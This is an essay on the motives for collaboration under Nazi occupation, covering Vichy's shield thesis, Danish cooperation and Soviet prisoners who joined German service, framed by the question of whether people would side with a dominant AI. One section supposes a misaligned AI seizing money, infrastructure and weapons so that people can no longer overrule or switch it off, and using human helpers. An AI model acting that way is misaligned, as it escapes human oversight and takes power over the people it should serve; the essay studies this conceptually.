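# Why people collaborated with Nazi occupation, and whether the same motives would lead people to side with a dominant AI

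## The occupation of Europe and the kinds of collaboration

In the history of the Second World War, collaboration means cooperating with the occupier of one's country in ways that help it, whatever the motive, and the term covers institutions as well as individuals. Nazi Germany conquered most of continental Europe between 1939 and 1941 and held much of it until 1944 or 1945. It governed with a fairly small staff of its own and a very large number of local people, including ministers, policemen, railwaymen, factory owners and volunteers in German uniform. Historians still argue about why these people helped. If an AI system with goals of its own came to hold power over people, would some of them help it, and would they do so for the same reasons?

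### How Germany ruled

Germany annexed Austria and the Czech Sudetenland in 1938, dismantled the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939 and invaded Poland that September, which brought Britain and France into the war. German troops landed in Denmark and Norway in April 1940. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, Luxembourg surrendered on 10 May, the Dutch army on 15 May and the Belgians on 28 May, and France signed an armistice on 22 June. At that point nobody knew how long the occupation would last, and a Catholic Herald review of Philip Morgan's *Hitler's Collaborators* remarks that it was reasonable to think the war was over.

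Yugoslavia and Greece fell in April 1941, and in June Germany invaded the Soviet Union. The war turned against Germany over the winter of 1942–43. Allied troops landed in French North Africa on 8 November 1942, the Germans marched into the unoccupied half of France three days later, and a German army surrendered at Stalingrad at the start of February. After the Normandy landings of June 1944, the Allies freed most of France and Belgium within a few months, but Norway, Denmark and part of the Netherlands remained occupied until May 1945. These dates matter to almost every question about motive, because a man who offered the Germans his services in July 1940 was making a very different bet from one who did so in July 1944.

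Germany had no common scheme for the countries it conquered. Its leadership made up occupation policy as it went along, according to Venema (2022) in *Supreme Courts Under Nazi Occupation*. Mlakar, in *Ideological Basis of Collaboration in Europe During World War II*, sorts the resulting forms of occupation into annexation, civil administration and military administration. It also helps to separate out two further groups: the countries that kept a government and the territories in the East that Germany treated as colonies.

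| Form of rule | Where | Who ran daily affairs |
|---|---|---|
| Annexation, in law or in practice | Western Poland, Luxembourg, Alsace, part of Lorraine, Eupen and Malmedy in eastern Belgium, part of Slovenia | German governors, mostly under German law |
| Direct civil rule | Norway, the Netherlands | A Reich Commissar answerable to Hitler, over the existing civil service |
| Military administration | Belgium with the French departments of Nord and Pas-de-Calais, the rest of northern France, Serbia, parts of Greece | A German military staff, over native officials |
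| Surviving government | Vichy France, Denmark until August 1943 | The country's own ministers, under German pressure |
| Colonial rule | Central Poland, the Baltic states, Belarus, Ukraine | German officials, with local people in the lower posts |

France belongs in three of these rows. The Vichy government, led by Marshal Philippe Pétain, was named after the spa town where it sat from July 1940. EHNE's *Occupation regimes and logic* explains that Vichy's laws also applied in the occupied north, but only after the German authorities there approved them. Denmark is also hard to place. Mlakar lists it under civil administration. But in a transcript published by Harvard Law School, a Nuremberg prosecutor told the court that Germany had set up no formal occupation authority there and had worked through German diplomats and the Danish Nazi Party.

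In Western Europe the Germans generally wanted to keep the existing administrations running. Werner Best, a Nazi official who toured them for a comparative report in 1941, called the arrangement a supervisory administration, in which a small German staff watches over local agencies that cooperate loyally and stay responsible for the work. His maxim was to govern little. Venema regards the theory as mostly academic, but the Germans had strong practical reasons to rely on local officials, who already knew the job, had some standing with the public and saved them a great deal of manpower. The Hague Regulations of 1907 also required an occupier to maintain public order and to respect the laws in force unless absolutely prevented, which gave native officials a respectable reason to stay in their jobs. Home-grown fascists were often less useful to the Germans. According to the article on collaboration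 in EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history, Berlin had little interest in replacing the old elites with extremists so long as those elites kept order.

Occupation was generally harsher in the East. According to GHDI, a collection of German historical documents, how harshly the Germans ruled a people depended directly on where Nazi racial doctrine ranked it. Roshwald, in *Occupied*, writes that Germany drew in western economies on unequal terms that still gave local industry and farming some reason to cooperate, whereas it nakedly exploited Poland and the Soviet lands. Mlakar adds that Germany tolerated eastern collaborators as a tactical convenience, and that a German victory would have ended any autonomy these groups had. People's possible motives for collaborating therefore varied with the regime they lived under. A Dutch civil servant could plausibly hope to protect something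 by staying in office, while a Ukrainian village policeman had much less to bargain with.

The bargain also got worse over time. After invading the Soviet Union, Germany demanded more weapons, food, workers and soldiers, and resistance grew. According to EHNE, the established elites began to draw back and committed supporters of Germany gradually replaced them, beginning to enter the French government at the end of 1943.

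### How the word became an accusation

Before the war, *collaboration* was a friendly or neutral word in French, used of playwrights or scientists who worked together. But Digeser (2022), in *Collaboration and Its Political Functions*, finds hostile uses before 1940, chiefly on the left. Italian socialists of the 1910s and 1920s used the label *collaborazionista* for comrades willing to work with the liberals, and radicals elsewhere denounced "class collaboration" with employers.

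Article III of the June 1940 armistice called on the French administration to collaborate with the German military authorities. At the end of October, after meeting Hitler, Pétain announced on the radio that he was taking the path of collaboration. He used the word as praise, to mean a partnership. Hitler did not see it that way, and Otto Abetz, the German ambassador in Paris, reported that Hitler stumbled over the word. Charles de Gaulle, who led the Free French from London, replied in December that France's "collaboration" in the war meant Germany's use of France for the war. By June 1943 a newspaper in Algiers was reporting that "notorious collaborators" had been executed in the middle of a street in Poitiers, and in 1945 the word had its modern sense in both French and English.

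In its new sense, "collaborator" means an accessory who takes orders from the real culprit. Digeser points out that after the war this suited Vichy's defenders well, because it drew attention away from what Vichy had proposed without German orders.

### Hoffmann's typology

In 1968 the political scientist Stanley Hoffmann, who had hidden from the Nazis in the south of France as a child, published a classification of collaboration that historians still use. Its main distinction is between state collaboration and collaborationism.

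In state collaboration, a government or administration cooperates with the occupier for reasons of state, above all to maintain order and keep the economy running, which the occupier also wants. It is involuntary when officials cooperate because they have to. This describes reasonably well the Belgian secretaries-general, senior civil servants whom the departing government authorised to run the country in May 1940. State collaboration is voluntary when a government tries to use that necessity to its own advantage, as Vichy did when it offered to round up foreign Jews.

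Collaborationism occurs when individuals and parties seek out the occupier. Servile collaborationists serve the enemy for safety or comfort, like the careerist who feigned Nazi zeal to get scarce goods and a better position. Ideological collaborationists argue for the German cause, and may also fight for it, because they believe in it. Léon Degrelle, leader of the Rexist movement in French-speaking Belgium, declared his fellow Walloons to be Germans and led a legion of them on the Eastern Front.

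An essay from *The Atlantic*, excerpted in History News Network's *How History Will Judge the Complicit*, presents Hoffmann's scheme differently. It first separates voluntary from involuntary collaboration, then divides the voluntary collaborators into those who pleaded the national interest and those who admired fascism or Hitler. Hoffmann did not treat his categories as rigid. He thought there had been "almost as many collaborationisms as there were proponents or practitioners of collaboration".

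The scheme combines two questions, who cooperated and why, so some people are hard to place. A minister who served the state and also hoped for a fascist France would belong on both sides of the main division. EHNE calls the boundaries porous and notes that many extreme collaborationists thought of themselves as patriots. The servile category is the most awkward of the four, because many later historians reserve "collaborationism" for people who wanted Germany to win and shared some or all of its ideology. That narrower definition works better for sorting motives, and it makes the careerist an ordinary collaborator whose motive was gain.

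### Where collaboration begins

Hoffmann's categories apply only to acts already judged to be collaboration. Digeser thinks the concept has clear central cases but no sharp boundary. People who took direct orders from the perpetrators, informed on friends, betrayed Jews in hiding, produced war materiel for the enemy or wrote in support of its crimes were collaborators by any definition. They contributed significantly to a wrong and acted on behalf of those committing it. Many other acts are harder to classify, such as saluting, taking a job, reporting a burglary to the police or negotiating for larger rations. Digeser thinks that for some of these acts, more facts would not settle whether they were collaboration.

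Occupiers and resisters both had an interest in where people drew the line between acceptable cooperation and treason. The occupier could present each small act of cooperation as innocent, which made the next, slightly worse act seem innocent too. Resisters drew the line more strictly, sometimes treating anything short of resistance as treason.

The philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin offer a tighter definition, which Digeser takes up. They argue that collaborators are "plan takers", who adjust their conduct to a plan that somebody else has made. By this test, French officials who took German orders and kept the water and electricity running in Paris probably count as collaborators, because the occupation needed what they did. Most of the women whom crowds punished after the liberation for relationships with German soldiers do not, since they followed no German plan and had little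 effect on the war. The definition fits Vichy's leaders less well, because they made plans of their own, and Digeser says that Vichy looks more like a failed perpetrator than a coerced accessory.

The German historian Werner Röhr defines collaboration more narrowly, with three conditions that Večeřa (2024) adopts in *‘Seidler’s List’*. The collaborator is responding to the occupation of his own country; he has a social and political base that does not depend on the occupier; and the occupier, while keeping him in full submission, respects some of his interests for a time. The first condition rules out William Joyce, who broadcast for Germany against Britain, which Germany never occupied. Večeřa calls such people traitors and converts. The second rules out the Gestapo's paid informers as mere instruments, although informing on one's friends is among Digeser's clearest cases of collaboration.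 An inquiry into motives has to include informers, as Digeser does, because they had reasons for what they did whether or not they had a political base.

Accommodation, which means adjusting to the occupier in daily life or work without supporting its cause, needs its own category. The historian Philippe Burrin, as reported by Digeser, thinks "collaboration" is the wrong word for ordinary French people who were only trying to get through the occupation. They had a confused picture of the occupier, had no idea how the war would end, disagreed about the national interest, and spent much of the day finding food. Mlakar says that only a minority resisted, so calling everyone else a collaborator would apply the word to nearly the whole population and leave nothing to explain. But "accommodation" can also be used too freely. Ignatieff (2023) notes that most occupied countries took two generations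 to admit how few people had resisted, and warns against now treating collaboration as normal and resistance as something for saints.

### Six explanations

Six explanations of why people went beyond accommodation come up again and again, in the collaborators' own defence and in the work of historians.

- They meant to protect their people, and believed that the Germans would do worse without them.
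- They were trying to stay alive, or to keep their families alive, under threat of death or hunger.
- They believed in the German cause, or in some part of it such as the war against communism.
- They expected Germany to win and wanted a tolerable place in the Europe that would follow.
- They carried on with jobs they already had, and the jobs came to include serving the occupier.
- They stood to gain money, goods, promotion or prestige.

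Few people had only one of these motives, and the list leaves out revenge on one's own society, which Večeřa thinks may have moved men like Joyce. Revenge fits a category he borrows from the sociologist Max Weber, action driven by emotion.

### Siding with a misaligned AI

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would reject. It takes power if it gains enough control of things such as money, computers, infrastructure or weapons that people can no longer overrule it or switch it off. A dominant AI is a misaligned AI, or a group of them, that has more power than any human government or is visibly close to it. Human help could be useful to such a system because the people are already in place, which is much the same reason the Dutch civil service was useful to Germany. At present, people guard the buildings that house the machines software runs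 on, repair those machines, sign the contracts and command the police. But a system with enough robots and automated factories might have no more long-term use for its helpers than Germany had for its collaborators in the East.

Siding with AI means knowingly helping a misaligned AI gain or keep power over other people. A clerk who approves a payment because a program has impersonated his manager has helped it, but his case is evidence about deception rather than motive. People in occupied Europe usually knew when they were dealing with the occupier, who, as Večeřa observes, spoke another language and often wore a uniform. An AI may be harder to recognise. People can also help knowingly without foreseeing where it will lead, as did officials who stayed on in 1940, who knew whom they were working for but could not know what the Germans would ask of them in 1942. Someone who helps an AI before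 it has any power over him is closer to Joyce than to a Belgian secretary-general, so the history of occupation bears more directly on an AI that is already dominant than on one still seeking dominance.

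## The claim that collaboration protected the nation: Vichy and the shield thesis

The explanation most favourable to collaborators is that they meant to protect their people. The shield thesis applies this explanation to whole governments, especially Vichy. According to the thesis, Pétain and his ministers stayed in France and cooperated with Germany to spare the French worse treatment, and they succeeded. The claims about motive and result are separate, because ministers may try to protect people and fail, or protect some by accident while pursuing something else.

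### The case for the defence

Pétain's trial opened in Paris on 23 July 1945. He read out a single statement and then stayed almost silent. *When Marshal Pétain was put on trial*, an extract in The New World from a book by the historian Julian Jackson, reproduces the statement at length. Pétain said he had governed "with a sword at my throat" and had humoured the enemy only to spare the French something worse. He said that while de Gaulle carried on the struggle from abroad, he himself had prepared for liberation by preserving "a France that was suffering but alive". He asked his accusers what would have happened to them without him. Jackson thinks little of the statement, and points out that Vichy began by attacking many of its own citizens, including Jews, freemasons and communists. But Pétain's question was fair, and historians still argue about the answer.

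Marnham notes, in a piece on Jackson's book, that the court that tried Pétain paid little attention to the Jews whom Vichy had helped to deport. The defence still had an answer, the "lesser evil" argument, which Joly (2023) traces from the post-war trials to the present in *Anatomy of a historical falsification*. Jacques Isorni, one of Pétain's lawyers, argued that the Marshal's government alone had protected French Jews, "perhaps weakly" (quoted by Joly elsewhere). Pierre Laval, Pétain's chief minister in 1940 and again from April 1942, made a similar argument. His daughter wrote in 1946 that he had stopped defending foreign Jews to protect French ones. The court sentenced both men to death. Laval was shot, and de Gaulle commuted Pétain's sentence to imprisonment.

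Robert Aron's *Histoire de Vichy* gave the thesis its scholarly form in 1954. Perrin (2026), in *Lumière sur les années noires*, summarises its central image as de Gaulle the sword and Pétain the shield, each defending France against Germany in his own way. Aron worked from testimony, as Crémieux points out, and many potential witnesses had reputations to defend.

Several writers have revived the idea. In 1971 the writer Alfred Fabre-Luce claimed in *Le Monde* that 95 per cent of French Jews had survived thanks to Pétain. In 2014 the polemicist Éric Zemmour, later a far-right presidential candidate, brought the thesis to a mass audience by claiming that Vichy protected French Jews and handed over foreign ones. He drew on Alain Michel, who published *Vichy et la Shoah* in 2012.

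Michel is harder to dismiss as an apologist, because he is a rabbi and historian who worked for almost thirty years at Yad Vashem, the Holocaust memorial and research centre in Jerusalem, and he grants that Vichy was antisemitic and complicit in mass murder. In a 2014 letter to the *New York Review of Books*, he argues that Vichy nonetheless tried to limit the Final Solution in France and succeeded, above all for French citizens. He credits Laval and René Bousquet, the head of Vichy's police, rather than Pétain. Gilbert's *Alain Michel Interview* records one piece of Michel's evidence, a February 1943 exchange in which, according to Michel, the SS chief in France and Heinrich Himmler acknowledged that Vichy was protecting French Jews.

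### What Vichy asked Germany for

If Vichy had acted as a shield, German files should mainly show it refusing or weakening German demands. The American historian Robert Paxton searched the German archives for *Vichy France* (1972) and found that Vichy made offers to Berlin, which mostly ignored them. Zemmour treats Paxton's work as an American attack on France. Joly replies that it built on research by Joseph Billig, Henri Michel and Eberhard Jäckel in the 1950s and 1960s.

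*France on Trial* (Jackson, 2023) reports that most people expected the armistice of June 1940 to be short-lived, because they thought Britain would soon lose and a peace treaty would follow. When Britain held out, the terms began to hurt. More than a million French prisoners of war stayed in Germany, the line between the occupied and unoccupied zones paralysed the economy, and France had to pay a daily sum towards the cost of its own occupation. The strongest part of Pétain's defence is that any French government would have wanted relief from these terms.

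But according to the historian Michael Mayer, whose account Perrin summarises, Vichy offered collaboration both to soften the armistice and to secure France a place in a German Europe. Hitler paid real attention to these offers only twice. The first time was in the autumn of 1940, after Vichy's forces at Dakar in West Africa had fought off the British and the Free French. Germany had just lost the Battle of Britain, and Hitler was considering a campaign against British naval power in the Mediterranean, for which he needed Spain, Italy and France. On 24 October, on his way back from a miserable ten-hour meeting with the Spanish leader Francisco Franco, he received Pétain in his railway carriage at Montoire.

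Pétain and Hitler talked for about two hours and settled nothing. The meeting mattered because Germany filmed it and because it led to Pétain's radio speech on collaboration. Nobody had forced Pétain to go, and he had his own reasons for wanting to see Hitler. On 13 December he dismissed Laval because collaboration had brought no tangible results. He continued the policy, though many French people took the dismissal as a sign that he disliked it.

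Vichy's first Jewish statute, dated 3 October 1940, excluded Jews from government service, including teaching, three weeks before Pétain met Hitler at Montoire. A law of the following day allowed prefects, the state's representatives in the departments, to intern foreign Jews, and on 7 October Vichy took French citizenship away from the Jews of Algeria. Marrus and Paxton write in *Vichy France and the Jews* that the German occupation authorities did not prompt this programme and at that stage mainly wanted to expel German Jews into the unoccupied zone. Joly ties the statute more closely to Germany, citing research by Mayer, Tal Bruttmann and others that links it to Vichy's decision to collaborate with a power that had announced its intention to "free Europe from the Jews".

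These readings are compatible, because a government can volunteer for something it expects a stronger partner to like. Either way, Vichy was not softening a German order. The statute also applied to French citizens, and its ban on state employment affected mostly them. This makes it hard to argue that Vichy meant to shield French Jews in 1940.

Hitler's interest revived in the spring of 1941, when French bases in Syria became useful to Germany in the Middle East. Admiral François Darlan, who by then led the government, signed the Paris Protocols on 27 and 28 May. They offered Germany military facilities in Syria, Tunisia and West Africa. Darlan hoped for concessions in return, so a defender of the shield thesis can explain part of the deal as a trade. But the deal also risked taking a defeated France back into the war, this time against Britain, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that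 Vichy was protecting the country. British and Free French forces took Syria that summer, and Hitler, who had turned to the invasion of the Soviet Union, lost interest. Darlan still pressed for more negotiations and kept offering help.

### Nationalists who collaborated

Part of the explanation lies in French politics. Pétain's supporters blamed the defeat on the parliamentary republic and the left, and used it to replace the republic with an authoritarian regime. Their programme, the National Revolution, replaced the motto "Liberty, Equality, Fraternity" with "Work, Family, Fatherland". Perrin observes that the programme could succeed only if Germany won the war. In *Vichy in the Tropics*, the historian Eric Jennings traces the programme in Madagascar, Guadeloupe and Indochina, far from any German army, and rejects the idea that Nazi pressure was behind it.

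Laval cared little for the National Revolution. According to Joly, he hoped as late as July 1942 that France would replace Italy as the second power in a Europe permanently under German rule. He and Pétain's traditionalists wanted different things from collaboration, but both based their plans on a German victory.

Political scientists have generally expected nationalism to make people resist a foreign occupier. *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance* (Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro, 2018) uses France to show that it can also lead to collaboration. Resisters and collaborators were both French nationalists, so love of country cannot explain who chose which side. The paper attributes the difference to domestic politics and the course of the war. Right-wing nationalists who expected Germany to win used collaboration to suppress and persecute the French left. Kocher and colleagues stress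 that Vichy's leaders could have gone on fighting in 1940 or changed sides later.

In June 1940, for instance, the government could have moved to Algeria, where French forces were undefeated. A defender of Pétain can answer that the Dutch and Norwegian governments left for London, and Germany put a Reich Commissar in charge of each country. It was reasonable in 1940 to fear that France would get one too.

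The answer is much weaker for November 1942. Once the Allies were in North Africa and the Germans were in the unoccupied zone, Pétain had lost most of what staying was supposed to preserve. His own followers in North Africa came over to the Allied side, but he disowned them. Perrin takes this as evidence against the post-war legend that Pétain had been playing a double game.

Many of these men probably did believe they were serving France. But Kocher and colleagues' argument implies that patriotism is a poor guide to whom a government will protect, since Vichy's leaders excluded many French people from their idea of the nation.

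### Vichy's hunt for German spies

Bowles (2005), reviewing a book by the historian Simon Kitson, reports that Vichy's secret services arrested about 2,000 people for spying for Germany between 1940 and 1942, although the armistice forbade this counter-espionage. At least 80 per cent of the suspects were French. German citizens were immune from prosecution, so the services sometimes hid them in solitary confinement for a year or more before releasing them. French military courts recommended about a hundred executions, and Vichy carried out between twenty and forty (Bowles gives differing figures). Paul Paillole, who ran the clandestine branch, claimed about fifty secret killings as well.

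Paillole and his colleagues later described all this as a complement to the Resistance, and they had some evidence for it. Most of the officers disliked the Germans and thought France would one day have to drive them out. They sometimes arranged for captured Allied agents to escape, and they forwarded reports on German military activity to London.

Kitson worked from the services' own files, which the Germans seized in 1943 and the Soviets later took to Moscow. He concluded that the spy hunt mainly defended Vichy's sovereignty, and that this supported collaboration because a government that could not police its own territory would have had little to bargain with. The same services arrested 177 British and Gaullist agents in 1941. They also guarded the colonies closely, because the empire was one of the few assets Germany might make concessions for.

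The regime could fight German intelligence and court Germany at the same time without contradicting itself. Kitson's finding supports the shield thesis a little, because it shows real hostility to the occupier inside the state. But the officers were protecting the state's authority, which the regime could then use against people living in France.

### The bargain of July 1942

It did so in the summer of 1942, and Michel's version of the thesis depends on what happened then. Germany had decided to deport the Jews of Western Europe but had few men to spare in France, so it needed the French police. On 2 July Bousquet met the heads of the German police in France, Carl Oberg and Helmut Knochen. According to the minutes, which Joly examines, Bousquet had "nothing against the arrests themselves" but found it awkward for French police to make them in the occupied zone. Knochen warned him that Hitler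 would not be sympathetic if France obstructed the arrests. Bousquet then offered to arrest foreign Jews throughout France, in whatever numbers the Germans wanted, explaining that Pétain had objected to the arrest of French Jews.

Historians disagree about whether this was a trade of foreigners for citizens. Jean-Marc Berlière, a historian of the French police who defended Michel's position in a 2023 book, thinks that protecting French Jews was the main issue at the meeting. Joly finds little support for this in the minutes. Bousquet also wanted autonomy for the French police in the occupied zone, which Oberg was still offering as an inducement. The Germans did not hide that they were sparing French Jews only for the time being. Above all, Laval's government wanted to be rid of foreign Jews anyway. On 3 July Laval told his ministers that one had to distinguish French Jews from "the trash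 sent here by the Germans themselves", and Pétain thought the distinction fair.

The French police did not keep to this distinction in the arrests that followed. The Germans had asked only for adults of working age, but in the mid-July round-up in Paris the police also took about 4,000 children. More than three-quarters of them were French, usually because their immigrant parents had declared them French. Berlière's co-author Emmanuel de Chambost objects that these children died because of their parents' status and that their own nationality made no difference. Joly answers that this is the problem, because Vichy was supposed to be saving French citizens and it sent around 3,000 of them to their deaths that summer.

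Vichy also refused some German demands. In his reply to Michel, Paxton grants that Vichy tried to spare its own citizens when the deportations began. In June 1942 it refused to let the Germans impose the yellow star in the unoccupied zone. That September, after Catholic bishops had protested, Laval asked for a halt to the deportation of naturalised Jews. In August 1943 he refused to make recently naturalised Jews deportable by stripping them of their citizenship. Germany did not retaliate. These refusals are the best evidence that Vichy protected anyone, and they probably saved some lives.

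They also suggest that Vichy could have refused more, which weakens the thesis. In July 1942 it still had an unoccupied zone, a fleet, an empire and a small army, and by August 1943 it had lost them all. Berlière replies that the military situation was different. Germany was indeed advancing in Russia and Egypt in July 1942, and a French refusal might well have carried more risk then. But Bousquet and Laval could at least have delayed. Joly points out that no clause of the armistice obliged France to hand over women and children.

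Joly also observes that almost half of the Jews deported from France, about 36,000 people, were sent between 17 July and 11 November 1942, when Vichy had the most freedom of action. This is slightly weaker evidence than he suggests, because Germany was also pushing especially hard for deportations in those months. It still counts against the claim that Vichy's autonomy kept the number down. In his review of *Persecution and Rescue*, Wolfgang Seibel's study of the negotiations, Paxton writes that Vichy gave the deportations crucial help in 1942 and then hesitated.

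Vichy's defenders often treat the 1940 statute as separate from the 1942 bargain. Marrus and Paxton argue that the early laws made the later arrests easier. Vichy had made Jews register their names and addresses, driven many of them into poverty, and interned some of the foreigners. Later it stamped *Juif* on identity cards and ration books. Jews who were French citizens were nearly as exposed as foreign Jews when the police came to arrest them.

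### Comparing survival rates

Whatever Vichy intended, about three-quarters of the Jews in France survived, a much larger share than in the Netherlands or Belgium.

| Country | Share of Jews killed | Who governed when mass deportation began |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 75–80% | A Reich Commissar, over Dutch secretaries-general |
| Belgium | 45% | A German military administration, over Belgian secretaries-general |
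| Norway | More than a third | A Reich Commissar, with a Norwegian Nazi government under Vidkun Quisling |
| France | 25% | Vichy, with German military rule in the occupied zone |
| Denmark | About 1% | Danish civil servants, a month after the government had stopped working |

The French and Danish figures come from Marrus and Paxton. Semelin gives the Belgian figure in *The Survival of the Jews in France 1940-44*. He also says there that only 20 per cent survived in the Netherlands, but in a later interview he puts the Dutch death rate at 75 per cent. The Norwegian share is uncertain because estimates of Norway's Jewish population range from about 1,700 to 2,100.

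The table supports the shield thesis only in part. A country that kept its own government could refuse German demands, but the outcome depended on whether that government did refuse. The two countries that lost the smallest share of their Jews were the two that had kept their own governments into the occupation. Finland, Bulgaria and Italy, which were Germany's partners and also governed themselves for most of the war, lost 2.8, 14 and 16 per cent. But Slovakia also had its own government, which deported most of the country's Jews in 1942.

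The contrast with Belgium is also smaller than it looks. More than 90 per cent of the Jews in Belgium were foreigners, so they should be compared with foreign Jews in France, of whom 35 to 40 per cent died. Belgium's government was in London, yet after appeals by Belgian dignitaries, Germany exempted Jews with Belgian citizenship from deportation until September 1943. Evidently a country did not need a government like Vichy's to win a temporary reprieve for its citizens.

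The comparison that best supports Vichy's defenders is with the Netherlands, which had no collaborating government and lost at least three-quarters of its Jews. The political scientist Jacques Semelin, who studies how Jews in France survived, attributes the difference to social ties. Interviewed in Le Nouvel Esprit public's *Les Juifs en France 1940-1945* (2022), he says that antisemitism was weak in the Netherlands but that Dutch Jews had few social ties to their neighbours. In France, Jews from long-established families had friends and colleagues to turn to, and could send their children to the countryside. Some 143,000 Jews were in the southern zone by early 1943. Organised rescue saved only about 10,000 people, and Semelin gives more weight to small acts of help and to the efforts of the Jews themselves. He concludes that the Jews in France who survived did so in spite of Vichy.

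His evidence supports the thesis on one point. Jews in the northern departments that the Germans ran from Brussels had a much worse chance of surviving than those in Marseille or Montpellier, and the unoccupied zone existed because Pétain had signed an armistice. But the armistice did not oblige him to pursue collaboration afterwards, and Bousquet's offer of July 1942 also covered foreign Jews in the southern zone, where there were no German troops to arrest them.

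Jews with French citizenship clearly survived at a higher rate than foreign Jews, though scholars disagree on the figures. Joly puts survival at just under 85 per cent for citizens and about 60 per cent for foreigners, whereas the Semelin interview gives 90 and 65. Joly counts 74,150 deportees, of whom 24,000 were French, and Semelin's number for the French is almost the same. If those 24,000 were 15 per cent of the French Jews, and the other 50,000 were 40 per cent of the foreign Jews, France had about 285,000 Jews and lost 26 per cent of them. Semelin's percentages would imply about 383,000 Jews and a loss of only 19 per cent, which contradicts his own overall figure of a quarter. He may be counting the French children of foreign parents with their parents, which would explain much of the difference.

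On either set of figures, the difference between citizens and foreigners is about 25 percentage points. Michel attributes it to Vichy's bargain, while Semelin attributes it to language, money and long-standing friendships, which would have helped French Jews under any regime. Both probably contributed, but nobody has found a way to measure how much each did.

The factors Fein compared across Europe in *Accounting for Genocide* (1979) included the type of occupation, the date of the deportations and pre-war antisemitism (Fein 2014). A comparison of five countries cannot separate the effects of so many causes. Marrus and Paxton add that German effort also varied. Germany never made the kind of effort in France that it later made in Hungary, because it was confident of French help. According to a summary of *Vichy France and the Jews*, France's situation was so unusual that such comparisons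 "tell us little".

Much of the dispute depends on what Vichy is compared with. If the alternative was a Reich Commissar and a death rate as high as the Netherlands', Vichy looks like a shield of some sort. Marrus and Paxton compare it with a France whose administration took no active part, and by that standard Vichy made things worse. Their comparison is more relevant for judging Vichy's leaders, who could have withheld their help in 1942 without giving up office. It is less useful for estimating what Germany would have done to a France with no government at all.

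### Denmark

The Danish government did roughly what Pétain claimed to have done. When Germany invaded on 9 April 1940, Denmark stopped fighting within hours, and Germany promised to respect its independence. The king, parliament, courts and police stayed in place. The government sold food to Germany and in 1941 joined the Anti-Comintern Pact, Germany's alliance against communism. But it passed no anti-Jewish laws, and Danish Jews did not have to register or wear a star. Denmark held a parliamentary election in March 1943, and the Danish Nazis won about 2 per cent of the vote.

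That August, after a wave of strikes and sabotage, Germany demanded a state of emergency and the death penalty for saboteurs. The government refused, and it stopped functioning when the Germans imposed martial law on 29 August. On the night of 1 October, German police set out to arrest the country's Jews, but a German diplomat, Georg Duckwitz, had leaked the plan to Danish politicians. Over the next few weeks Danes ferried more than 7,000 people to Sweden. The Germans caught fewer than 500, most of whom survived the Theresienstadt camp.

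The order of events in Denmark is probably the best evidence from occupied Europe that cooperation protected people. Germany left the Danish Jews alone for more than three years, because persecuting them would have meant losing a quiet country and a reliable supplier of food. It moved against them within weeks of losing the government's cooperation. By then they had still not been put through the registration and impoverishment that had made French Jews so easy to find.

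Denmark also had advantages that France lacked. Its Jewish community numbered fewer than 8,000, neutral Sweden was a short boat trip away, and the war was going badly for Germany by the time the arrests began. Werner Best, who had argued for little direct German rule, was now Germany's plenipotentiary in Copenhagen, and his officials did not pursue the fugitives very hard. Private citizens carried out the escape after the government had stopped functioning.

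A comparison with Norway helps a little in weighing these points, because Norway also bordered Sweden and had an even smaller Jewish community, yet lost more than a third of it. Norway's legitimate government was in exile, and Quisling's regime registered Jews, seized their property and had Norwegian police arrest them. The comparison favours the Danish policy, but the Norwegian deportations came almost a year earlier, before Sweden had publicly offered to take in all the Jews of Denmark.

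Unlike Vichy, the Danish government cooperated with Germany on trade and diplomacy but refused to persecute its Jews. However, in June 1941 Danish police arrested several hundred communists at Germany's request, and parliament then banned their party, in breach of the constitution. About 150 of those communists were still in a Danish camp when the Germans took it over in 1943 and deported them to the Stutthof concentration camp.

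## Collaboration to stay alive

Vichy's ministers said they had cooperated to protect France, but many people who worked for Germany in Eastern Europe did so because they or their families might well have died otherwise. This motive is easiest to see among captured Soviet soldiers, because Germany let them starve and then offered some of them a way to survive.

### Soviet prisoners of war

Germany captured nearly six million Soviet soldiers during the war, and about three million of them died in captivity. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Treatment of Soviet POWs*, almost 5,000 prisoners died every day in October 1941, and by February 1942 hunger, cold, disease and shooting had killed two million of the 3.3 million men captured by then. Germany generally followed the Geneva Convention with prisoners from other countries.

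In August 1941 the German army set a ration of 2,200 calories a day for Soviet prisoners who worked. Nobody could live on that for long, and many prisoners got 700 at most. Men slept in holes they had dug and ate grass and leaves. In October Eduard Wagner, the army's quartermaster-general, cut the ration for prisoners who did not work to 1,487 calories, and they rarely got even that. At a meeting in November he acknowledged that these men would die. They made up more than half of the 2.3 million prisoners Germany then held.

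A prisoner's best chance of survival was therefore to make himself useful. Ordinary labour was often not enough, since more than half the men died on some work details. One man whom the Soviets captured in German service told his interrogators that volunteers for the German army ate like German soldiers. The army called these volunteers *Hilfswillige* ("willing helpers"), or Hiwis for short. Most of them drove, cooked, interpreted, looked after horses or cleared mines, and some fought partisans. Estimates of their number range from several hundred thousand to 1.4 million. The highest figure covers every kind of auxiliary unit, so it probably includes many men who had no choice.

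Germany did not starve its Soviet prisoners in order to recruit them, though a starving prisoner faced the same offer whatever the planners intended. Hitler opposed using Soviet citizens as soldiers or police, but commanders in the East who were short of men recruited them against his instructions. Historians still disagree about how far Nazi ideology, rather than a collapse in supply, caused the deaths of 1941. Starvation was a wasteful way to recruit, because it killed most of the possible recruits and discouraged other Soviet soldiers from defecting.

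According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Photograph of Trawniki Men at Belzec Killing Center*, many prisoners saw joining as their only way to survive, but others supported the Nazi cause, opposed the Soviet government or hoped to profit from the persecution of Jews. Soldiers who deliberately crossed the lines before the Germans had starved them must have had motives other than hunger, and anti-Soviet nationalism was one.

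Collaboration was most common among the peoples whom Nazi doctrine ranked higher, such as Ukrainians and the Baltic nations. This may reflect sympathy, especially as the Soviet state had repressed several of these groups, but Germany also chose whom to ask. In August 1941 it ordered the release of Ukrainian, Baltic, Caucasian and ethnic German prisoners, but not of Russians, who were the great majority of prisoners.

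The Germans doubted that the auxiliaries were loyal. They kept most combat units of former prisoners away from the fighting, fearing desertion. After Stalingrad more of the men did go back to the Soviet side, and late in 1943 Hitler ordered the rest to Western Europe. In 1945 Georgian soldiers in German service rebelled on the Dutch island of Texel. Some of these men were probably only responding to the course of the war, but their conduct does not suggest much attachment to Germany.

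### The guards trained at Trawniki

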